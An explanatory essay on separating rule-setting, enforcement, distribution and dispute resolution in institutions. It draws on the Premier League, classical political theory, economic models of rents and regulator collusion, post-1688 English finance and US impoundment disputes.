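# Separation of powers in institutions: splitting rule-setting, enforcement, distribution and dispute resolution

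## What does it mean to separate an institution's powers?

Separation of powers means dividing a governing institution's functions among different bodies, none of which may exercise another's function. Political writers developed the idea for states in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and most people know it as the split between legislature, executive and courts. It applies equally to a regulator, a company or an online community, since these also make rules for people, enforce them, handle money and settle disputes.

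A sports league does all of this openly. Rule-setting means making general rules that apply to everyone in a class, which in a state is the legislative function. In the Premier League, the top division of men's football in England, the 20 clubs make the rules themselves. Each club has one share and one vote, and 14 clubs must support a change, according to the BBC's *Who runs the Premier League?* The Premier League's *Off the Pitch* describes the resulting handbook as a contract about how the clubs will treat one another and their fans.

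Enforcement, the executive function, covers detecting breaches and acting on them. In the Premier League this is the job of a Board, which can investigate a club and make it produce documents, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains. The Board can also punish breaches, though the league caps its fines at £100,000.

Distribution means collecting, holding and allocating money and other resources. The league divides its central funds, such as television income, among the clubs by a formula in the same rulebook. Some also goes to clubs in the divisions below, which belong to the English Football League (EFL), and the two leagues bargain hard over the amount. Gallagher (2026) reported in November, in *Premier League and EFL close to £4bn funding agreement*, that the Premier League was offering £320 million a season in "solidarity payments", up from the current £140 million, and that the EFL wanted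 £27 million more.

The last power, dispute resolution, is the judicial function of deciding whether someone broke a rule in a particular case and what follows. The Board deals with minor breaches itself. For a substantial breach, it usually sends a complaint to the Chair of a Judicial Panel, who appoints an independent commission to hear the case. Clubs can appeal. In one case, a commission ordered a ten-point deduction for Leicester City and an appeal board cut it to six (Sewlikar and Lloyd, *Relegation Is No Shield*, 2026).

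A league could hand out these functions quite differently:

| Function | Full fusion | Partial separation (roughly the Premier League) | Full separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-setting | A commissioner | The clubs, by 14 votes out of 20 | An assembly of clubs that does nothing else |
| Enforcement | The same commissioner | The Board | A compliance office that investigates and brings charges |
| Distribution | The same commissioner | The clubs, through the sharing formula they vote on | A fund with its own trustees |
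| Dispute resolution | The same commissioner | The Board for minor breaches, independent commissions for substantial ones | A tribunal for every case, however small |

Fusion of powers means that one body or one majority controls two or more functions, as parliamentary governments do by design. At the other extreme, Vile (1998), in *Doctrine of the Separation of Powers*, describes a "pure doctrine" of complete separation for the three classical branches, and remarks that few people have ever held it and fewer have put it into practice. Most real institutions fall between these extremes.

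America's National Football League (NFL) comes closer to fusing these powers. Under its constitution the Commissioner, the league's chief executive, can set and interpret policy, discipline clubs and coaches, and arbitrate disputes between them. When Brian Flores, a coach, sued the league and several clubs for racial discrimination, they asked the courts to send his claims to arbitration. In *Flores v. N.Y. Football Giants* (2025), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused. It called the procedure in the league's constitution "arbitration in name only", because Flores would have had to submit his claims to the chief executive of an organisation he was suing. Florio (2026), in *NFL's arbitration clause takes another hit*, reported another setback for the league in December, in a New Jersey case against the Jets. The NFL's powers are still not fully fused, because its 32 clubs take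 part in amending the constitution.

### Separation, division and checks

People use "separation of powers" loosely, for almost any arrangement that keeps one person from running everything. Waldron (2013), in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, picks out five principles that tend to run together:

- the separation of the functions of government from one another;
- the division of power, which counsels against leaving too much of it with any one person, group or agency;
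- checks and balances, under which one body must consent to another's act, or may block it;
- bicameralism, the requirement that two assemblies pass each law;
- federalism, the allocation of some powers to the centre and others to states or provinces.

The football example shows how the first three differ. If the Premier League replaced its Board with two boards, each of which investigated, charged and judged the clubs in half of the country, that would divide power without separating it, because each board would still be both prosecutor and judge. The Football Association (FA), the governing body of English football, must consent to every amendment of the league's rules. This is a check, because a second body takes part in rule-setting but no function moves from one body to another. The independent commissions are a separation, because they judge the substantial cases that the Board brings.

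Waldron argues that separating powers, unlike dispersing or checking them, depends on sorting the functions correctly. A regulator's in-house tribunal, which is part court and part government office, can hold dispersed power or act as a check as well as any other body. It is a problem only for someone who thinks that judging and administering are different kinds of activity and should be done by different bodies. A system can also separate its functions and still have unequal branches. A legislature may rank above the other branches because they act only on laws it has passed, and this is consistent with separation as long as legislators leave enforcement and judging to others.

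Waldron also finds a faint form of separation within a single person. During the Troubles in Northern Ireland, judges in the Diplock courts often tried criminal cases without a jury. A judge would direct himself as he would a jury, make distinct findings of fact, and only then consider the sentence. Waldron thinks this is better than blurring the roles but far from sufficient.

In practice, separation and checks tend to occur together because, as Vile explains, the pure doctrine relies on each branch keeping to its own function and provides no means of restraining a branch that oversteps. To keep the branches separate, constitution-makers have therefore given each a small part in another's work, through vetoes, impeachment and similar powers.

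Sunstein (2025), in *The Separation of Powers is a They, Not an It*, divides separation in the strict sense into six prohibitions. The legislature, the executive and the courts are each barred from exercising the other two branches' powers. If distribution counts as a separate function, there are twelve prohibitions, since each of four bodies may not perform the other three's functions.

Sunstein argues that each of the six rests on a judgement about how particular institutions are likely to behave, not on logic alone. Each therefore needs its own defence, and one can hold where another fails. American government follows them unevenly, since the executive branch decides many individual cases and the Senate tries impeachments. The Premier League also follows them unevenly. Its clubs do not judge one another, which respects the ban on rule-setters judging, but the Board's power to fine breaches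 the ban on enforcers judging, at least for small sums. A yes or no answer to whether the league has separation of powers would hide this difference.

### Where the idea came from

According to Vile, separation first appeared as a coherent theory in England during the seventeenth-century civil war, when government by a mixture of King, Lords and Commons no longer seemed to fit. Later writers return to the early statement in John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). Locke wanted a large assembly to make the laws and then disperse, so that its members would have to live under what they had passed. If they also carried out the laws, they could exempt themselves. Besides the legislative and executive powers, he named a third, the "federative" power over war, peace and alliances. He thought it different in kind from the executive power, but both needed the force of the community behind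 them, and he judged it almost impracticable to put that force under separate commands.

The familiar division into legislative, executive and judicial powers comes from Montesquieu (1748), in *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty*, the eleventh book of *The Spirit of the Laws*. He first listed a legislative power, an executive power over foreign affairs and security, and an executive power over civil matters, by which the ruler punishes criminals and decides disputes. A few lines later he renamed the third the judiciary. He wrote that there could be no liberty where the same person or body both made and executed the laws, or where the power to judge was joined to either of the other two. Waldron complains that Montesquieu mostly asserted this without arguing for it. Montesquieu also didn't want the branches to be completely separate, since he let the king reject laws, though not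 write them.

That concession mattered forty years later, when critics of the proposed United States Constitution complained that it blended the branches. In *Federalist, no. 47* (1788), James Madison agreed with them that the accumulation of all powers in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny", but denied that the Constitution came close to this. He pointed out that Montesquieu had taken Britain as his model, where the king could veto laws and appointed the judges, and one house of Parliament served as the highest court of appeal. Madison concluded that Montesquieu must have meant only that the same hands should not hold the whole power of two departments.

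Madison then went through the state constitutions and found none that kept the departments wholly apart. Massachusetts forbade each of its three departments to exercise the powers of the other two, which amounts to Sunstein's full list. Yet its governor had a qualified veto over legislation, and its senate tried impeachments.

The "whole power" test is very easy to pass if read literally. A ruler who made every law and decided nine cases in ten would pass it. Madison seems not to have meant it that way, because he also wrote that some states had gone wrong by "too great a mixture" of powers, and that none had adequately provided for maintaining in practice the separation they had on paper. The test identifies when a free constitution has plainly failed, but not how much mixing is safe before then.

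None of these writers gave money a branch of its own. Vile notes that some earlier writers had used longer, more practical lists of a sovereign's powers, with six or more entries, including control of the coinage and the fixing of weights and measures. The three abstract functions replaced those lists. Montesquieu called the raising of public money "the most important point of legislation", which makes taxation part of rule-setting, while the executive usually pays the money out. The Premier League also treats distribution as part of rule-setting, since its formula for sharing money is a rule in its handbook.

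### Separate in what respect?

Vile counts at least five senses of the word "power" in this literature, from sheer ability to the people who hold office, and he prefers to talk about agencies, functions and persons. An institution can separate some of these without separating the others. Venice, in Montesquieu's account, separated agencies and functions but not persons. It had one council to make laws, another to execute them and a third to judge, but their members all came from the same body of nobles, so the three made up "almost one and the same power".

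Virginia in the 1780s had nearly the reverse problem. Its constitution forbade anyone to exercise the powers of more than one department at a time, except that county justices could also sit in the assembly. So different people held each department's powers, but the legislature appointed the governor, his council and all the principal executive and judicial officers, and every three years it removed two councillors of its choice. Appointing officials and removing them are separate powers. The British king of Madison's day, for example, chose judges by himself but could dismiss them only when both houses of Parliament asked him to.

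Control over funding also gives one branch power over another. Montesquieu wanted Parliament to vote the executive's money year by year, because a permanent grant would end the executive's dependence on Parliament. In *The Federalist 48*, Madison worried about the power this gave a legislature, which alone had access to "the pockets of the people" and influenced the pay of everyone in the other departments.

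Those who fund an institution do not necessarily control its funding, as English football now illustrates. Gallagher (2026), in *Premier League clubs face bulk of £20.3m regulator bill*, reported that the new Independent Football Regulator, a body outside the leagues, planned to charge the clubs it supervises £20.3 million a year, with the richest paying up to £1.8 million each. This gives the clubs much influence over the regulator only if they can refuse to pay or get the sum reduced. A compulsory levy at a rate the regulator proposes is a weaker means of control than Montesquieu's annual vote.

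The need for information is easier to overlook. Montesquieu thought the legislature should have no right to halt the executive but must be able to examine how its laws had been carried out. He criticised Crete and Sparta because their magistrates gave no account of their administration. Similarly, a tribunal that sees only what the prosecutor chooses to send may reach the prosecutor's conclusions even if its members are secure in their posts, well paid and free of conflicts of interest. The Premier League's commissions are in a better position because, as Sewlikar and Lloyd note, they have some powers to investigate for themselves.

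### Capture

Much of the worry behind these arrangements is about capture, which means steering an institution's decisions towards the interests of a ruler, a faction, a firm or its own staff, and against the interests of those it should serve. Locke feared something similar when he wrote that lawmakers who also executed the laws would come to have "a distinct interest from the rest of the community". If 14 Premier League clubs agreed on a sharing formula designed to deprive the other six of money, they would have captured rule-setting while fully following the voting rules. The only remaining check would be the need for the FA's consent.

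Capture differs from fusion, since a single body can hold every function and still serve its members honestly, while a formally separate body can in effect be controlled by the people it regulates. Separation can even make some kinds of capture easier. Sunstein values the requirement that an executive must choose to enforce what a legislature has passed, because the government can then punish someone only when both agree. But he adds that the executive may be "in thrall to well-organized private groups" and may not care about clean air or safe workplaces. Such a group would need the help of every body along the way to turn the law against a rival, but only one to stop the law from being applied to its own members.

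## Why should separate hands prevent abuse?

Madison did little more than Montesquieu to explain why uniting the powers of government leads to tyranny. Waldron points out that Madison quoted a few lines of Montesquieu's reasons and said that other passages explained them more fully, but never identified those passages. Later writers have had to supply most of the argument. Some argue that people are biased when they judge their own cause, or that rule-setters take care when they must live under their own rules. Others say that coercion is safer when two bodies must agree to it, or that exercising power in stages shows more respect to the people under it. Economists have since modeled how much officials can take when one body holds power and when several do.

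### Judges in their own cause

The best-known English statement that nobody should judge their own cause is *Dr Bonham's Case* (1610). Thomas Bonham, who had a medical degree from Cambridge, practised in London without a licence from the College of Physicians. The College fined him, using powers that Parliament had confirmed, and imprisoned him when he carried on. Bonham sued for false imprisonment and won. Edward Coke, the chief justice of the Court of Common Pleas, objected that the College's censors were judges who passed sentence, officials who issued the summons, and parties who would receive half of the fine. He also read the statute as allowing the College to imprison people for bad medical practice, but not for practising without a licence.

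The College had three stakes in the verdict: it would collect money, it had already accused Bonham, and its members competed with him. Paying the whole fine to the Crown would have removed the financial stake, but the College would still have been ruling on its own accusation against a rival. The argument therefore supports taking dispute resolution away from anyone who collects the fines, brings the charges or competes with the accused. It bears much less on whether one body may both set rules and enforce them.

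A judge's stake in the outcome matters most in close cases. A biased judge and an impartial one will both convict on overwhelming evidence and differ only where the evidence is balanced. So the College could have been right in nearly all its convictions and still have been an unfair judge. Since a review of past verdicts may not reveal this bias, it makes sense to forbid the conflict of interest without waiting for proof of harm.

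Having common-law judges decide medical disputes loses some expertise, because physicians know more about medicine. A tribunal with some medical members can recover part of that knowledge, but it may also bring back part of the bias. No system can ensure that judges never have a stake in the outcome, since a country's courts sometimes have to rule on their own powers.

Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist, rejected the separation of powers. During the Night of the Long Knives in June 1934, Hitler ordered his guards to murder hundreds of people, including the leaders of the paramilitary SA. Schmitt defended the killings as a form of judging. As Sunstein recounts, Schmitt held that a true leader is always a judge, and that anyone who separates the two roles makes the judge either the leader of the opposition or its tool. This argument fails if the leader can be wrong, because a ruling against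 him may then be correct, and Schmitt's scheme leaves no one who could find that out.

### Rules that could catch their makers

Locke wanted to keep legislators out of enforcement so that they could not exempt themselves from their own laws. A small calculation shows why this separation might improve the laws.

Suppose the 20 clubs of the Premier League are voting on a rule that will cost one club £30 million and bring each of the other 19 clubs £1 million, a net loss of £11 million. If the clubs can choose the victim, 19 of them gain and the rule passes easily. But if an independent body applies the rule and every club is equally likely to be the one that loses, each club has a 95% chance of gaining £1 million and a 5% chance of losing £30 million. That is an expected loss of £0.55 million per club, so all 20 should vote against the rule.

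The protection depends on the clubs not knowing whom the rule will harm. If it applies only to recently promoted clubs, and there are six of these, the other 14 are safe and have exactly the votes they need. Waldron makes the same point about laws that use categories such as race or gender, which let legislators write a general rule that they know will burden other people. He adds that a fanatical legislator may be willing to suffer under an oppressive law, and that party ties between legislators and officials can undo the separation. He therefore considers separation necessary but not sufficient for Locke's protection to work.

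Lawmakers can also escape a law by repealing it. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who thought sovereign power indivisible, argued that a sovereign who can repeal a law whenever it becomes inconvenient is not really bound by it. The same is true of an assembly that can change a rule as soon as one of its members breaks it. Locke's argument therefore also needs some obstacle to quick repeal, such as a requirement that changes apply only to later conduct.

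Legislatures can also target particular people instead of passing a general rule. Waldron describes how, after the American Revolution, Madison and others worried about state legislatures that passed resolutions against individuals, putting them out of business or confiscating their estates. The United States Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are legislative acts that punish particular people without a trial. Such an act defeats Locke's purpose because the legislators who vote for it run no risk of being punished under it.

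Many rule-setters never live under their own rules, so Locke's incentive is weak or absent for them. The staff of a financial regulator do not run banks, and the owners of a social network may hardly use it. Separation still has some value in these cases, because a regulator that does not control enforcement cannot write a rule aimed at one bank and be sure that it will hurt only that bank.

### Coercion that needs two bodies to agree

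When a legislature makes something a crime, it does not also decide whom to prosecute. Sunstein sees this as a protection because prosecutors have different incentives and traditions from legislators, and may decide to do nothing. He asks readers to imagine a country in which every crime led to a prosecution, or in which the legislature chose which ones did. He sees a similar protection when Congress authorises a department to regulate part of the economy. The department may answer "not now" or even "not ever", and Congress may have been counting on it to hold back where rules would be too intrusive.

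Hobbes objected that if one person had the power of judging and another the power of executing, "nothing would be done". He exaggerated, since many countries divide these powers and still punish criminals. But he was right that requiring agreement makes both good and bad actions less likely.

Sunstein accepts much of this. On certain assumptions, he writes, the two layers are "a cure that is worse than the disease". If the enforcer is lazy or corrupt, the public might be better off if the legislature enforced the law itself. Much depends on how one defines liberty. A second body that can refuse to act gives extra protection to a factory owner who wants the government to leave the factory alone, but it is an extra obstacle for workers who want the government to make the machinery safe. Sunstein connects this to the New Deal, the American reforms of the 1930s, whose supporters thought that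 dangerous work and other private harms could limit people's freedom as much as government could. He still concludes that requiring the executive's agreement is a crucial safeguard of at least one form of liberty.

Another drawback of discretion is that an enforcer who can decline to act can also choose whom to pursue. The power to pick targets then passes from the legislature to the prosecutor. Courts correct this only in part, because they see only the people the prosecutor charges.

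The need for two consents also supports checks more than it supports separating functions, because two identical committees that could each veto a prosecution would meet that need as well as a legislature and a prosecutor would.

### Power used in ordered stages

Waldron thinks the kind of work each body does matters a great deal. He takes an example from A. V. Dicey, a Victorian constitutional lawyer. Servants lured Voltaire away from a duke's table and beat him while their master looked on, and when Voltaire complained, he was imprisoned in the Bastille. Waldron argues that this would have been wrong even if Voltaire had deserved a beating. A legislature should first have passed a general law against whatever he had done, naming the penalty. A court should then have let him face his accusers and give his side. After that, officials should have decided how and when to carry out the sentence,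 leaving time for an appeal.

Waldron calls this "articulated governance", meaning government that acts through distinct, successive stages. He counts ten between the first proposal of a law and its final enforcement, though he doesn't think the number matters. The stages matter because of what people can do between them. After the legislature publishes a law, people have time to learn about it and arrange their lives around it, while the agencies plan their inspections. If a case comes to court, the accused can argue about what the law means as well as about what happened. The purpose is to channel power, not necessarily to reduce it, and to give people several chances to understand or contest what is happening to them.

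On Waldron's view, each body must do its own kind of work, and its consent alone is not enough. The legislature should think only about the general question, not about Voltaire, while the court should think about Voltaire and the law but not about what would suit the government. Waldron mentions the Soviet practice of "telephone justice", in which powerful people told judges how to decide. A conviction obtained this way would pass a test that only required the executive and the court to agree, but it fails Waldron's test because nobody has actually judged the case.

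The same reasoning applies inside a single agency. Many regulators write rules, enforce them and decide cases. Waldron asks that such an agency keep these processes apart, and as far as possible the staff too, so that there is a real rule-setting stage before anyone applies the rule. He does not insist that the legislature take back the rule-writing. He also thinks that an elected leader with a mandate for a policy still has to put it through these stages before using force on anyone.

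Hobbes expected his all-powerful sovereign to follow some of these stages too, by publishing laws before punishing anyone and having courts apply them. Waldron thinks this is better than blurring the roles but not enough, which is also his view of the Diplock judges. He finds that Hobbes slips back into treating judging and punishing as one thing.

Ordered stages are slow, and people have long complained about this. Some of Montesquieu's contemporaries, tired of the lengthy procedures of French courts, admired Turkish justice as they imagined it, in which a pasha heard a dispute, had the parties beaten as he saw fit and sent them home. Montesquieu was appalled, because he believed that legal formalities kept a monarchy from becoming a despotism. Waldron admits that modern government may have moved too far from the old pattern to recover it, but he thinks we should at least know what we are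 losing.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the way power is used matters apart from its results. Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian philosopher, complained that Montesquieu's discussion of the separation of powers did not mention the greatest happiness of the greatest number. Someone who agrees with Bentham will value the stages only as far as they prevent mistakes or help people to plan. Even on Waldron's view, the stages do not guarantee against cruelty, because a legislature can pass a savage law and a fair court can then apply it accurately.

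### Separating taxing from spending

In *The Federalist*, Madison called dependence on the people the primary control on government, but thought "auxiliary precautions" were also necessary. *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1997) turns a version of this idea into a formal model. It treats a constitution as an incomplete contract, which leaves room for abuse of power. Elections are the main way to discipline officials, but they are not sufficient.

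The reason is easiest to see with a single ruler. Suppose that the ruler controls a budget of 100 and could take all of it. The voters can see what the ruler takes, but their only punishment is dismissal. Staying in office is worth 40 to the ruler. In these models a rent, written r, is what an office-holder takes for private benefit at the public's expense. A ruler who takes everything gets 100 and loses office. One who takes only what the voters will tolerate gets r + 40. The ruler will therefore hold back only if

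r + 40 ≥ 100, so r ≥ 60.

If the voters threatened to dismiss anyone who took more than 50, the ruler would get 90 by complying and 100 by taking everything, and so would take everything. The voters would be left with nothing, whereas they would keep 40 if they tolerated 60. A more attractive office would help, since r falls to 30 if the office is worth 70. Electing someone else wouldn't help if all the candidates are equally selfish, as the simplest models assume.

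Forteza and Pereyra (2017), in *The trade-off between governance and checks and balances*, split the decision between two bodies, using a simple version of the device that Persson and colleagues introduced. The executive sets the total amount of rents, and the legislature then decides how to divide it between the two of them. The legislature will keep all of it, whatever the total. The executive foresees that it will get nothing, and it dislikes seeing the legislature enrich itself, so it sets the total at zero. In the running example, the voters' loss falls from 60 to zero, although both bodies are as greedy as the single ruler was.

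In a real budget, one committee might set taxes while another decides how to spend the revenue. The tax committee gains nothing from raising money that the spending committee will waste or steal, so it has a reason to keep taxes down. The spending committee would like to take more money but can't raise it. Persson and colleagues conclude that checks and balances work by creating a conflict of interest between two bodies while still requiring both to agree on policy, and both conditions are necessary.

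Without the conflict, the two bodies can act as one. Suppose they agree to raise 100 and share it. If the old office worth 40 has become two offices worth 20 each, they stand to lose 40 between them, and the voters must again tolerate rents of 60, as if the office had never been divided. Such a deal is hard to make, however, because the executive must set the total first and trust the legislature to hand over a share afterwards. If they deal only once, the legislature has no reason to pay. Membership of the same party, or the prospect of many more budgets together, could make its promise believable.

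Separating powers can harm voters if the separate bodies don't have to agree. In *Separation of Powers and Accountability*, an earlier version of the paper, Persson, Roland and Tabellini warn that it can create a "common pool" problem, in which each body draws on the same money and ignores the cost to everyone else.

To see how, one has to ask why the office was worth 40. Suppose that its value comes entirely from the rents that its holder expects to take in later years. An office that yields 60 a year is then worth two-thirds of a year's rents. Now let two bodies draw on the same budget of 100, neither needing the other's consent, and let the voters tolerate rents of r from each. A body that behaves gets r now and keeps an office worth two-thirds of r. One that grabs everything gets what the other has left, which is 100 − r. So each will behave only if

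r + ⅔r ≥ 100 − r, so r ≥ 37.5.

The two bodies together now take 75, compared with 60 under the single ruler. Each office is worth only 25, so the threat of dismissal is weaker, but each body could still seize 62.5 on its own. The numbers are invented, but the danger does not depend on them. If a ministry and a parliament could each draw on the treasury without limit, they would be more separate than most real ones, but the public would be poorer.

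Requiring two bodies to agree can also block useful decisions. In Forteza and Pereyra's model, a reform replaces the status quo only if both bodies want it. They assume a legislature that always prefers the status quo, so the arrangement that stops all the rents also stops every reform, including those that voters need. This is one reason why voters sometimes help a president remove the checks. Similarly, a tax committee that answers to people who gain little from public spending will withhold money from useful projects as well as wasteful ones.

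### Separating what regulators know

So far we have assumed that voters know exactly what officials take. In practice, officials often know much more than the public, and Persson and colleagues find that separation, with suitable checks, can also help voters get information out of them. A ruler who alone knows the cost of a flood defence can say that it costs twice as much and keep the difference. This is harder if a rival body also knows the true cost and would benefit from revealing it.

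The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort applied a related idea to bribery in *Separation of Regulators against Collusive Behavior* (1999). In their model, a firm knows its own costs and wants the government to overestimate them so that it can charge more. Regulators sometimes find evidence of the true costs, and the firm can bribe them to hide it. The government can prevent this by rewarding regulators for reporting what they find, but the reward must be at least as attractive as the bribe. Laffont and Martimort show that it can be cheaper to keep regulators honest if each sees only part of the evidence.

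As a simplified example, suppose there are two damaging facts about a water company's costs. If neither comes out, the company will overcharge its customers by £100 million. If one comes out, it can still overcharge them by £20 million. If both come out, it can't overcharge at all. A single regulator who has found both facts can demand a bribe of up to £100 million to stay silent, so the government must offer a reward of £100 million for a full report, which is as much as the customers save.

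Now let one regulator find one fact and another regulator find the other. The government promises £20 million to each if both of them report, but £80 million to a regulator who reports alone. The company has two ways to respond:

- It can bribe one regulator. The other will still report, so the company protects only £20 million of overcharging, and it must offer at least £20 million to match the lost reward. It gains nothing.
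- It can bribe both. Each regulator knows that it could earn £80 million by speaking up while the other stays silent, so the company must offer £160 million to protect £100 million. It loses by doing this.

Both regulators therefore report, and the government pays £40 million for honest reporting instead of the previous £100 million. The company's position is even worse if neither regulator knows whether the other has found anything, because a regulator who might be the only one with evidence will want more than £20 million to stay silent.

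This depends on several assumptions. The regulators must not cooperate. If they did, one could keep quiet while the other reported alone, and they could share £80 million instead of £40 million. They must be able to hide evidence but not invent it, because a large reward for a lone report would otherwise encourage false accusations. The government must be honest and pay what it has promised. The two facts must also be worth more to the company hidden together than hidden separately. If hiding each fact were worth £50 million regardless of the other, the government would have to pay £50 million for each report, and splitting the work would save nothing in this example.

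Dividing information can also prevent regulators from detecting fraud. Some frauds become visible only when one person compares two sets of accounts, so regulators who are not allowed to share evidence could miss them. The case for separation is therefore stronger when each regulator's evidence is useful on its own.

### How much does a second body add?

The economic models suppose that everyone is selfish. It is perhaps more realistic to suppose that most officials are honest and some are not, and then to ask how often two bodies will fail together. Let p be the probability that each body is corrupt, and let ρ be the correlation between them, which is 0 if one body's corruption tells us nothing about the other's and 1 if they are always corrupt or honest together. The probability that both are corrupt is

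p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two bodies each have a probability p of being corrupt, and the correlation between them is ρ, both are corrupt with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). The first term is the chance of two independent failures, and the second is the extra risk from whatever the bodies have in common. If p is 10%, both are corrupt 1% of the time when they are independent and 5.5% of the time when the correlation is 0.5. A second body reduces the risk by 9 percentage points in the first case and 4.5 in the second, so a correlation of 0.5 removes half of the benefit.

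Correlation can have many causes. Two officials may owe their jobs to the same party, two auditors may depend on the same client, and two AI models may have learned the same errors from similar data. In the formula, ρ represents the correlation whatever its cause, but neither the formula nor the fact that a constitution names two bodies is enough to determine its value.

Honest bodies also make mistakes. Suppose that each body wrongly blocks 10% of good acts, and that these errors are independent even where corruption is not. An act passes only if every body approves it, and an abusive act passes only if every body is corrupt. The results are:

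| Arrangement | Abusive acts that pass | Good acts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 10% | 10% |
| Two bodies, independent | 1% | 19% |
| Two bodies, corruption correlated at 0.5 | 5.5% | 19% |
| Three bodies, independent | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Alexander Hamilton faced this trade-off in *The Federalist* when he defended the president's veto. He admitted that the power to prevent bad laws "includes that of preventing good ones", but thought the losses would be well worth it. Whether he was right depends on how common abuse is and how much harm it does. If 20 of every 100 proposed acts are abusive, a second independent body stops 1.8 more abuses and blocks 7.2 more good acts, so it is worth having if an abuse does more than four times as much harm as the loss of a good act. If corruption in the two bodies is correlated at 0.5, the second body stops only 0.9 more abuses but still blocks 7.2 more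 good acts, so an abuse would have to do more than eight times as much harm. That may well be true of wrongful imprisonment, but is much less likely for a delayed building permit.

The same arithmetic supports Sunstein's concession about corrupt enforcers. A polluter who wants to escape a good law needs only one of the two bodies to be corrupt. The chance that at least one is corrupt is 19% if they are independent, nearly double the 10% for a single body. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 14.5%. Correlation therefore helps people who need the government to protect them from someone else, although it weakens protection against the government itself.

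These figures also assume that each body works as hard as it would alone. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* calls the failure to do so "informational free riding". Its author reports that university decisions reviewed in several stages occasionally came out worse than they would have after one. This is only one academic's experience. But reviewers don't have to relax to an extreme degree for two reviews to be worse than one. A reviewer who works alone might miss 10% of bad cases. If two reviewers each relax because the other is there, and each misses 40%, then 16% get past both. Two reviewers do better than one careful reviewer only if each misses less than about 32%.

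Separating functions may limit this problem better than adding reviewers. Two committees that ask the same question can each hope that the other has done the work. A court deciding whether Voltaire committed an offence can't rely on the legislature to have investigated, because the legislature was never supposed to consider his case.

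## Why keep control of money apart from the other functions?

In the economic models above, corrupt officials take money. One body can also use money to control another. Hamilton, in *Federalist 78* (1788), wrote that the executive "holds the sword of the community", while the legislature "commands the purse" and also makes the rules. The courts control neither, which is partly why he thought them the least dangerous branch. Lacking control of money also leaves them vulnerable, because someone else has to pay them.

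In the next essay, *Federalist 79*, Hamilton warned that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". The United States Constitution forbids Congress to cut a federal judge's pay while the judge is in office, but this protects only salaries. Congress could still refuse to pay for clerks and courtrooms, until cases took so long that officials had little to fear from a lawsuit. A funder can also reward bodies that do as it wishes by giving them more money.

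Letting each body raise its own money would end this dependence but create a different problem. A police force funded by fines has a reason to look for offences, and a king with his own income can ignore Parliament.

### England before and after 1688

The Stuart kings of seventeenth-century England could pressure judges because the Crown paid them and could dismiss them at will. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, describe how two chief justices lost their posts for ruling against the Crown. One was Coke, who had decided Dr Bonham's Case. In time, most of the remaining judges supported the king.

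Control of taxation restrains a government only if the government has no other source of money. Parliament's main power over the Crown was its ability to refuse taxes, but using it partly defeated its purpose because kings looked for money elsewhere. They sold monopolies and collected customs duties without consent, and in 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safety. In the 1630s, new customs duties almost made the Crown solvent, which would have let it rule without calling Parliament.

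Kings also borrowed, often by force. In 1617 James I took about £100,000 from lenders in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but not the principal, which the lenders did not get back until 1628.

After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, only Parliament could raise new taxes, and it soon gained the right to audit government spending. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament set aside a particular tax to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. When lenders founded the Bank of England in 1694, the law barred it from lending to the Crown without Parliament's consent.

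North and Weingast argue that these changes made the government's promises believable. Before, a king could rewrite the terms of a loan on his own whenever he ran short of money. Now he needed the consent of a Parliament that represented people with wealth to lose. Parliament couldn't spend as it liked either, because it could grant money only for purposes the Crown had proposed. This resembles the two-stage budget that Persson and colleagues later modeled, although North and Weingast say in a footnote that it was not a true separation of powers. Its designers worried much more about restraining the Crown than about protecting it from Parliament.

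Their evidence is government borrowing. Debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, or roughly 40% of national output. Interest rates on the long-term loans they list fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in 1731.

Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, reply that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution, partly because of wars. They also moved with Dutch rates, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries with weaker protection of property. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

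The interest rates are weak support for North and Weingast's argument. Two of the loans in their list received royal assent in the same month, March 1694, one at 14% and the other at 8%. Lenders' trust in the constitution can't have changed that much within a month, so the terms of each loan must have mattered a great deal. The amount borrowed is better evidence. Lenders had never before lent an English government anything like £17 million. But Parliament had also agreed to much heavier taxes, and some lenders may have trusted the revenue more than the constitution. The two explanations are hard to separate because Parliament agreed to the taxes in exchange for its greater say in government.

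### Withheld spending in the United States

A president who needs the legislature's consent to spend money may still refuse to spend what it has approved, which is called impoundment. Without limits on impoundment, the president could cancel any programme after Congress had funded it, and Congress could not override the decision as it can a veto.

American courts have mostly stayed out of such disputes because, as Bagenstos (2026) explains in *The Crisis of Appropriations Law*, they relied on Congress to defend itself. An agency that ignored what Congress expected could lose money or face new restrictions in the next year's budget, a quicker remedy than a lawsuit. But this works only if Congress wants to punish the agency. When the president's party controls Congress, the conflict of interest that Persson and colleagues consider essential may be missing.

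The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president who asks Congress to cancel spending withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request. If Congress does nothing, the president must release the money. But much of the government's authority to spend expires on 30 September, so a president who asks late enough can withhold the money until the authority to spend it expires. Budget experts call this a "pocket rescission".

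President Trump used a pocket rescission in 2025 to block $4.9 billion of foreign aid, the first in nearly 50 years. The Supreme Court declined to stop him and gave much weight to his authority over foreign affairs, according to Freking's *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* (2026). On 25 September 2026 he tried again with domestic programmes, most of them for refugees and migrant children. Roll Call's *Trump’s funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026) put the amount at $810 million. Five days remained in the fiscal year, and the House was away until after the November election.

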